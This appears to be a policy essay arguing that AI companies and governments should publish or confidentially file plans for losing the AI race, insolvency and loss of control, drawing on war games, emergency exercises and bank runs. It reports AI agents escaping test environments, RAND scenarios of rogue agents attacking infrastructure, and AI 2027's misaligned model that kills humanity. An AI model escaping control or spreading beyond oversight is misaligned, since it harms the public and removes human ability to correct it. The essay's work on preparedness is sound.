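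A week later Anthropic amended its filing to warn about going too fast. 凤凰网's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026) quotes the company's admission that it had earlier been slow to notice when AI greatly accelerated its research, and that its models might improve faster than its safeguards. Anthropic expected that it might soon cross its own threshold for explosive AI-driven progress, though no existing model had. It also said it did not intend to let Claude design new models without effective human oversight.

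Both warnings concern Anthropic's use of AI to speed up its research, which protects it against losing the race but makes loss of control more likely. Investors and everyone else would want to know which risk the company would accept if it were clearly losing, but developers have published only partial answers.

Anthropic has said that it would support a pause in development if "multiple well-resourced labs" near the frontier, in several countries, stopped under the same conditions (quoted in Fortune, 2026). This condition is reasonable, but it doesn't address what a company should do if it is losing alone. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company to relax its safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable protections. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, and would have to announce the adjustment publicly.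 The policy isn't reassuring, but it does give outsiders some idea of how OpenAI might behave under pressure.

OpenAI made the oldest and boldest commitment in its 2018 charter. It promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project with compatible values that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. A typical trigger would be the project having a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI was a small nonprofit at the time, and a company with hundreds of billions of dollars of computing to pay for would find it very hard to stop selling. The charter also left OpenAI to judge whether its rival's values were compatible. Still, it shows that a developer can publish a plan for coming second without losing its staff or donors.

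### War games that America loses

Military planners routinely run war games that their own side loses. In March 2019 David Ochmanek, an analyst at RAND, told a Washington audience that American forces were badly beaten in RAND's games against Russia and China. CNAS (2021), a defence think tank, wrote that the Pentagon's own games reportedly showed its planned forces could not deter or defeat Chinese aggression. In November 2024, shortly before he became defence secretary, Pete Hegseth said of the games against China that "we lose every time" (Taipei Times (2025)).

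He was exaggerating, or speaking of particular games. In a 2020 US Air Force game, American forces stopped an invasion of Taiwan but suffered heavy losses, and they used some aircraft that did not yet exist. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, another think tank, played out an invasion 24 times and published the results in 2023. In most runs the United States, Taiwan and Japan prevented a Chinese victory but lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft. Officers can learn from losing a game which base fails or which missile stock runs out first, and losing is no disgrace if the organisers meant the game to be hard.

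*Overmatched* (The New York Times, December 2025) described a classified Pentagon assessment called the Overmatch brief, which covers how China could destroy American aircraft, large ships and satellites in a war over Taiwan, and where US military supply chains are weakest. The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment prepared the brief, and Asia Times reports that senior White House officials received it over several years. In March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office closed and asked for a plan to rebuild it. There is no good evidence that he ordered the closure because the office's findings were gloomy.

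Publicity had little visible effect. Ochmanek's remark spread widely because he put it crudely. Congress later created a fund for deterrence in the Pacific, but military commanders had been asking for one anyway. Within days of the newspaper's account of the Overmatch brief, the Senate passed a $900 billion defence bill by 77 votes to 20. Slate's *This Newspaper Editorial Should Be Making Pentagon Leaders Sweat* (2025) complains that the Pentagon's overseers were not shaken at all. Neither disclosure caused a disaster, but a published warning of defeat can be easy to ignore.

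### Countries that are already behind

Chinese developers discuss being behind quite openly. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years at 20 per cent or less. The difference in spending helps explain his low estimate. Brookings reports that Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone.

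This candour also serves a purpose, since executives who blame a shortage of chips want more of them. Anthropic says that in China it is mainly officials and state media who call American export controls futile. If so, the Chinese government is about as reluctant to admit weakness as the American one, and being behind makes losing the race easier to discuss mainly for people who don't speak for the state.

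Europe has done the most to plan for losing the AI race. In a 2024 report for the European Commission, Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, wrote that it was too late for the EU to build full challengers to the big American cloud companies, because the attempt would take money from industries where Europe had better prospects. He recommended keeping enough European capacity for sensitive government and business data, and applying AI in industries where Europe was already strong. Draghi risked little by saying this, because Europe was already widely known to be behind and he was not running for office.

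Smaller countries can also cooperate. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, said in January 2026 that Canada was working on AI with other democracies so that it would not have to choose between dominant powers and giant technology companies. Foreign Affairs' *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* expects other middle powers to try to build systems outside the rivalry. American officials planning for defeat could learn much from these governments, which already have to decide which foreign models to trust and what to keep at home.

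### Deterrence, morale and fallback agreements

The main argument against admitting possible defeat, which Senator Russell made in 1958, is that it encourages the enemy. How much it does depends on what the enemy already knows. Chinese officers know what their own missiles can do, so they probably learned more from the Overmatch brief about American thinking than about the military balance. Allies may have learned more, and a government that doubts American help might seek its own terms with China. China has not attacked Taiwan since the disclosure, but this proves very little because it hadn't attacked before the disclosure either.

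Rivals can test each other's released AI models within hours, so a government that admitted to being six months behind would reveal hardly anything about those models, though it might reveal something about unreleased ones. It would reveal much more by publishing the concessions it would make to end the race. Washington could therefore publish plans for American hospitals to use Chinese models safely and keep its negotiating position secret.

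The morale argument is stronger for companies, because an engineer can change employers more easily than a soldier can change armies. Google came through the leak of the Sernau memo well, but it had enormous advertising profits. A developer that depends on investors' money might not recover from a similar leak.

A country gains most from an agreement if it starts preparing it while still ahead. Suppose the winner of the race would gain $1,000 billion, but haste and accidents would destroy $200 billion of it. A country with an 80 per cent chance of winning can expect $640 billion from racing, so it could demand at least that much in an agreement to slow down. If it waits until its chance has fallen to 40 per cent, that minimum drops to $320 billion. Anthropic makes a similar point about safety talks with China, which it thinks would go best while America has a large lead. But a leader that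 feels sure of winning sees no reason to negotiate, and a follower that expects to overtake would rather wait.

Officials could still draft the terms before either side wanted them. Anthropic says it would support a pause, but even that would need rules on how to measure each company's computing power, who may inspect the datacentres, and whether a developer that is six months behind may catch up before it stops.

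## What the silence costs and what it protects

The argument that AI companies and governments should publish their response plans depends on four claims:

1. The outcome could happen.
2. Planning for it would reduce the harm.
3. Planning in private is not enough, because other people also have to act.
4. Publishing a plan would do less damage than it prevented.

If the outcome is possible and planning helps, that is a reason to write plans, but publishing them needs a further reason.

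### Whether a possible disaster deserves a plan

It is hard to deny that most of these outcomes are possible in some form. AI agents have broken out of test environments, an AI company once valued at more than $1 billion has gone bankrupt, and for three weeks the US government decided who could use two of Anthropic's models. But a company that planned for every possible event, such as an asteroid hitting a datacentre, would have no time for anything else. An outcome has to be likely enough, or harmful enough, to justify planning for it.

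A cheap plan passes this test easily. In the invented example, a $5 million plan would prevent a tenth of the $100 billion of harm caused by an event. Leaving leaks aside, society gains if the chance of the event is above 0.05 per cent. The objection is stronger against expensive preparations, such as a second set of control systems for the power grid, and against planning for events that have never happened at full scale. The industry insiders who told Curi they expected a major event within a year did not explain how they reached that estimate. There is good evidence that these outcomes are possible, but very little on how likely the severe versions are.

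### What exercises achieve

The response to the Manchester Arena bombing is some of the best evidence that planning reduces harm. On 29 March 2017 health staff in Manchester took part in Exercise Socrates, which simulated an attack on the city's airport with 187 casualties. They worked in real time with a draft plan that set in advance how many patients each hospital would take. Less than eight weeks later, a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the arena. The health service used the same plan that night, so ambulance controllers didn't have to ring round the hospitals asking who had room.

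*The role of emergency preparedness exercises* (Skryabina, Betts and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 86 health staff who had responded to attacks, nearly all of them in Manchester, and interviewed 21. Staff who had taken part in an exercise rated their training higher than the others did (3.61 against 3.06 on average), but did not rate their own response significantly higher (4.06 against 3.94). In the interviews, staff said they had found problems with the blood supply during the exercise and fixed them before the attack. One responder kept operating theatres free for patients with head injuries, and believed that this saved lives.

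The results fall short of the "strong objective evidence" that the researchers claim. Staff judged themselves and chose whether to answer, and some of the researchers worked for the public health agency that had helped with the exercises. But the survey may understate the benefit of the exercises, because staff who had missed them worked that night beside colleagues who had taken part.

The type of exercise also seems to matter. Of the 28 staff who had taken part in Socrates, 24 said it had improved their ability to respond. Only five of the 13 who had attended Exercise Elsa, a discussion around a table a week earlier, said the same about Elsa. OpenAI says that in its own exercises, teams discuss and work through scenarios, which sounds more like Elsa.

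The police had also rehearsed, but it helped them much less. In May 2016 Greater Manchester Police took part in a mock terrorist attack at a shopping centre, which overwhelmed the force duty officer, the inspector who takes charge at the start of a major incident. Jersey Evening Post's *Police inspector in charge of bombing response ‘overburdened by number of tasks’* reports that the chair of the public inquiry into the bombing called the exercise a "significant missed opportunity". When the bombing happened a year later, the officer on duty again had too much to do. In November 2022 Greater Manchester Police admitted that it had failed to plan effectively and had not acted on the lessons of earlier exercises.

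Planning reduces harm only if someone uses the plan to change something. An AI developer could rehearse a shutdown, discover that nobody knew who could order it, and file the report without fixing the problem.

Beyond Manchester the research is thin. The United States has spent more than $20 billion since 2002 on preparing for health emergencies, yet *A Conceptual Framework to Measure Systems’ Performance during Emergency Preparedness Exercises* found little systematic data for comparing what programmes achieved. Ten of 15 articles in the review *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* described a single exercise. Many evaluations record how people feel afterwards. More than 85 per cent of participants in the Cook Islands and Mongolia thought they were better prepared after a pandemic exercise, according to *Preparing for the next respiratory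 pathogen pandemic*, but a fantasy document can also make people feel prepared. *Using exercises to improve public health preparedness* reports that countries that had trained together credited the exercises with improving their response to the 2009 flu pandemic. The same participants rated exercises lowest for finding gaps, which is one of the main reasons to hold them.

A Democratic aide told Curi that Washington can set party differences aside in a real crisis, as it did over COVID and in 2008. A sceptic could also argue from this that governments improvise well enough. Such cooperation helps to pass emergency laws and spend money within weeks, but it would be of little use to an engineer with an hour to decide which datacentre to disconnect.

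### Who else needs the plan

The strongest evidence that private planning is not enough comes from RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, in which players act as the US president's senior security advisers. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the same scenario. In it, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones and utilities kills 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading around the world.

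The players wanted to work out who was responsible and to switch off only the dangerous machines. They did not know which machines those were, or whether the manufacturers, some of them abroad, could switch them off. They thought they would need AI companies to help analyse the agents, because most of the expertise is in the private sector, and network owners to tell them what the agents were doing. They also wanted a channel to the Chinese government that officials had opened before the crisis. They thought the United States had not done the thinking or built the capabilities that a response plan would require.

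If they were right, the response could fail even when a developer's own plan worked perfectly. But each run lasted two hours and required no preparation, and RAND built the scenario around loss of control. Only 17 of the 50 players were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts. Any player who knew of a classified plan would have had to keep quiet about it.

The people who need a plan can receive it privately. Larkfield, the invented developer, could send its shutdown procedure to its cloud suppliers, the electricity company and a government office, all under a duty of confidence. This would meet most of the needs that the RAND players described, which is a good argument against publishing the whole plan.

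Private briefing works less well when nobody can list the affected people in advance. Before July 2026, OpenAI would have had no particular reason to brief Hugging Face, let alone a neglected German wiki, about runaway agents. Customers are also hard to list, since a clinic may use a developer's model through another company's software without knowing whose model it is. The people affected need a page or two on whom to contact, how soon the developer will warn them and how long the service will continue, but they don't need the shutdown procedure.

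Private circulation also excludes the most useful critics. Larkfield's suppliers want its business, so they may not tell it that its plan is poor. Critics with no such interest found the weaknesses in Anthropic's draft bill within days of it leaking.

### How true information does harm

The hardest claim to defend is that publication prevents more damage than it causes. In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He listed more than two dozen kinds, and at least six could apply to a response plan.

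| Hazard | What it means | How a response plan could create it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Specific details help someone to do harm | An attacker learns which network link the response team depends on |
| Attention | Discussion draws people to a danger that was known but neglected | The choice of scenarios suggests where the developer feels weakest |
| Signalling | An action reveals something about the person who takes it | Lenders take an insolvency plan as a sign of trouble |
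| Commitment | Knowing something makes a promise or threat less credible | A government with a costed rescue cannot convincingly refuse one |
| Norm | Good behaviour depends on what people expect of one another | Lenders who stayed because the others were staying begin to leave |
| Recognition | A public statement ends a useful pretence | The company can no longer let customers assume that its safeguards always work |

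Separating the hazards helps because they need different remedies. Larkfield can remove a data hazard by deleting the network diagram. Deleting details does not reduce a signalling hazard, because the lenders react to the plan's existence. The recognition hazard is largely gone for Anthropic and OpenAI, since both have publicly admitted that their safeguards failed.

Public discussion of a danger can draw the attention of people who would exploit it, which is known as an attention hazard. In a 1999 memo that a journalist later found on a computer in Kabul, the al-Qaeda leader Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote that the group had become aware of chemical and biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. This is a reason to be careful about publishing a ranked list of the ways a model could do harm. But secrecy can attract attention too. Bostrom notes that an adversary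 who discovers an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that it is valuable. He also notes that a rather dull book by a former British spy became a bestseller after the government tried to ban it.

There is also good evidence that disclosure can trigger runs. In September 2007 the BBC reported that the British bank Northern Rock had asked the Bank of England for emergency support. The support was meant to make the bank safer, but customers queued to withdraw their savings until the government guaranteed deposits. Banks will pay to avoid sending such a signal. Olivier Armantier and colleagues estimated in 2015 that during the financial crisis US banks paid about 0.44 percentage points more in interest to avoid borrowing from the Federal Reserve's emergency window. The premium rose to 1.26 points after Lehman Brothers failed, which is $126 million on a one-year loan of $10 billion.

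A bank run is different from a panic, although institutions often speak of the two together. A depositor who joins a run may be acting sensibly, because the bank can run out of money. Lee Clarke, the sociologist who studied fantasy documents, argued in 2002 that people caught in disasters seldom panic and usually help one another. Players in two of the four sessions of the RAND game worried about the public's reaction and disagreed about what to ask of people. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment needed for the recovery. Officials would do better to settle that argument before a crisis. Institutions therefore have good reason to keep parts of an insolvency plan confidential, since publishing them could start a run, but fear of public panic is a weak justification for saying nothing about losing control of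 an AI system.

Silence that supports a commitment deserves more protection than silence that avoids embarrassment. In one of Bostrom's examples, a driver in a game of chicken wears a blindfold so that the other driver knows he cannot swerve at the last moment. A government that refuses to estimate the cost of a rescue is similarly trying to convince lenders that it won't provide one, and its silence is worth protecting only if they believe it.

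Bostrom's list of hazards can help an editor decide which paragraphs to take out of a plan, but it isn't enough to justify keeping the whole plan secret. He did not try to measure how common or serious the hazards are, or to weigh them against the benefits of information.

### What publication could prevent

Silence can also do harm. In the worst case, it hides that nobody has prepared at all, as at Fukushima, where TEPCO had no spare generators on high ground. If a plan does exist, its mistakes may go uncorrected because no outsider has read it. Hospitals, suppliers and other governments may be unable to prepare. And people may lose trust in the institution if they find out what it was hiding. Even a company with an excellent secret plan may cause all of these harms except the first.

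Of the costs of silence, loss of trust is the one researchers have come closest to measuring. In *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?*, Amir, Levi and Livne (2018) compared attacks that companies disclosed with attacks that they withheld and outsiders later discovered. Withheld attacks were associated with a fall of about 3.6 per cent in the company's share value in the month of discovery, and disclosed attacks with a fall of 0.7 per cent. The difference cannot all be attributed to silence, because companies tended to disclose the milder attacks and withhold the worse ones.

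Suppose, however, that the whole difference was punishment for hiding the attack. A company that disclosed an attack would lose 0.7 per cent for certain, while one that hid it would lose 3.6 per cent only if somebody found out. Hiding it would still bring a smaller expected loss whenever the chance of discovery was below about 19 per cent (0.7/3.6), so investors' anger alone may not be enough to make companies open. The study also concerned attacks that had already happened, and a company might lose much less for never publishing a plan for one.

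Experiments on public relations suggest the same. Laura Arpan and David Roskos-Ewoldsen found in 2005 that people thought an organisation more credible when it revealed a crisis itself than when somebody else did. Nobody has run a comparable test on response plans, or measured how much harm resulted because a hospital or supplier couldn't read one.

### Making plans safer to write and share

If every company must have an insolvency plan, lenders can't infer anything from the fact that a company has one. The US Treasury applied the same principle in October 2008, when it persuaded nine large banks to accept $125 billion of public capital together. Some of them said they didn't need it, but if only the weak banks had taken the money, taking it would have shown that they were weak. Requiring all leading AI developers to have insolvency plans would work the same way. It would also make silence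 more revealing, as Dye's model implies, so a company that refused to release even a summary would look worse than it does today.

A universal duty would not stop a bad plan from leaking or apply to developers in other countries. It could also produce plans that comply with the rule but would fail in practice. Regulators could reduce that problem by changing the scenario every year and announcing it late.

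Confidential filing protects more of the contents. The bank resolution plans are the closest precedent, and California and the EU already receive some confidential documents about loss of control. An official can question a six-hour shutdown time without alerting customers or attackers. But a regulator that holds every developer's plan is an attractive target for spies, so it might be safer for officials to read the most sensitive parts at the company's offices. Confidential filing also doesn't help people who have to make their own preparations, unless the regulator tells them what they need to know. At a minimum, the regulator could publish which companies had filed, which plans it had rejected, and, in general terms, why it rejected them.

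Delaying disclosure can also keep it from causing a run. In October 2008 the Bank of England secretly lent money to Royal Bank of Scotland and HBOS, which were close to failure. The loans reached £61.6 billion at their peak, and the Bank revealed them only in November 2009, when the danger had passed. Secrecy probably helped to prevent another run like the one on Northern Rock. But in the meantime, Lloyds shareholders had voted to take over HBOS without knowing about its emergency loan. Some of them sued, and in 2019 a judge found that Lloyds should have disclosed the support, though he was not persuaded that disclosure would have changed the result.

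Delayed publication suits information that nobody needs for a decision in the meantime. An AI developer could release the results of a shutdown drill a year later, once it had fixed the faults. AI systems change so quickly that a year-old report would give an attacker little help. Readers would also learn less from it about the company's current readiness, but they could at least check whether the company was honest about its failures.

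Legal protection could reduce the fear of lawsuits. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of mistakes from American pilots and other aviation workers. It removes the names, and the aviation regulator generally does not penalise people who promptly report an unintentional violation, though this protection does not cover accidents or crimes. The scheme protects individuals who report mistakes, so it is only a partial model for protecting a company's analysis of its own weaknesses. A broad legal privilege would tempt Larkfield to put every awkward fact into a "safety review" and keep it from the people it had harmed. A narrower law, like New Jersey's on patient safety, could protect Larkfield's discussion of how its shutdown might fail but leave its system logs and drill dates available to a court.

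An independent body can also do some of the planning. It has no lenders to reassure, and a government can commission its work, then either use the conclusions or treat them as an outside opinion. In spring 2025, Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister, held a full-day exercise with the think tank CIGI and participants from government, universities and business. CIGI published the resulting report, *AI National Security Scenarios*.

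### What outsiders have written, and what they could not know

The UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science) began work on scenarios for AI in 2030 during 2023. Its staff chose five uncertainties, such as how capable and how safe AI would be, and gave each two extreme outcomes, making 32 combinations. They removed the incoherent ones, leaving 13, and experts voted on the final five. GO-Science published the full set only in April 2025. The delay concealed less than it might have, because a 2023 GO-Science paper on the most advanced AI had already discussed a range of scenarios to 2030.

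GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) replaced the scenarios in June 2026 because AI, investment and geopolitics had changed so much since they were written. In the most extreme of the new scenarios, "Take-Off", AI outperforms experts at almost all mental work, misaligned systems pose severe risks, and competitors neglect safety as they race. GO-Science left out anything the UK government might do in response, so that departments could test their own policies against each future. It also gave no likelihoods, and stated on the first page that the document was not government policy. These conditions let officials describe a disaster quite freely, but readers don't learn what any department would do about it.

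RAND's exercises come closer to response planning, because the players have to make recommendations to the president. Rich Girven of RAND reported 52 runs of nine scenarios, totalling more than 1,400 player hours, and RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now reports hundreds of simulations. The results are mostly lists of what the government lacks. For example, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) recommends better biological surveillance and early warning, among other measures. An older game, Intelligence Rising, concentrates on the race to build advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) drew on 43 games over four years and concluded that racing is destabilising and that international cooperation is crucial for avoiding catastrophe. These conclusions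 are the impressions of the people who ran the games. They can suggest ways a race might go wrong, but they can't be used to estimate how often it would.

The best-known outside account is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published with four co-authors in April 2025. It follows a fictional American developer, OpenBrain, month by month. China steals one of its models, a later model turns out to be misaligned, and an employee leaks the evidence to the press. A committee of executives and officials must then decide whether to slow down. In one ending, the committee carries on and the AI eventually kills humanity. In the other, it slows down and regains control, but a very small group of people gains enormous power. The story shows how loss of control, state control of a company and the fear of losing a race could affect one another. No leading developer has published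 anything comparable about itself.

Even Kokotajlo, who had worked inside OpenAI, had to invent the committee and its rules. Outsiders don't know who can order a shutdown at a real developer, how long it takes to find every copy of a model, or which lenders could demand their money on the same day. Their guesses can be badly wrong. OpenAI's staff looked into an alarm about agents reaching the internet during a test and let the test continue, though a scenario writer in early 2026 might reasonably have assumed that a developer would stop it.

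Even with access to dozens of experts, GO-Science concedes in its *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* that it does not know what the most advanced models will be able to do, who will own them or how safe they will be. Companies cannot know all of that either, but they could supply many of the practical details. A developer unwilling to publish its plan could play the Robot Insurgency scenario with the engineers who would be on call, and let RAND report how long they took to find the agents and who gave the order to stop them.
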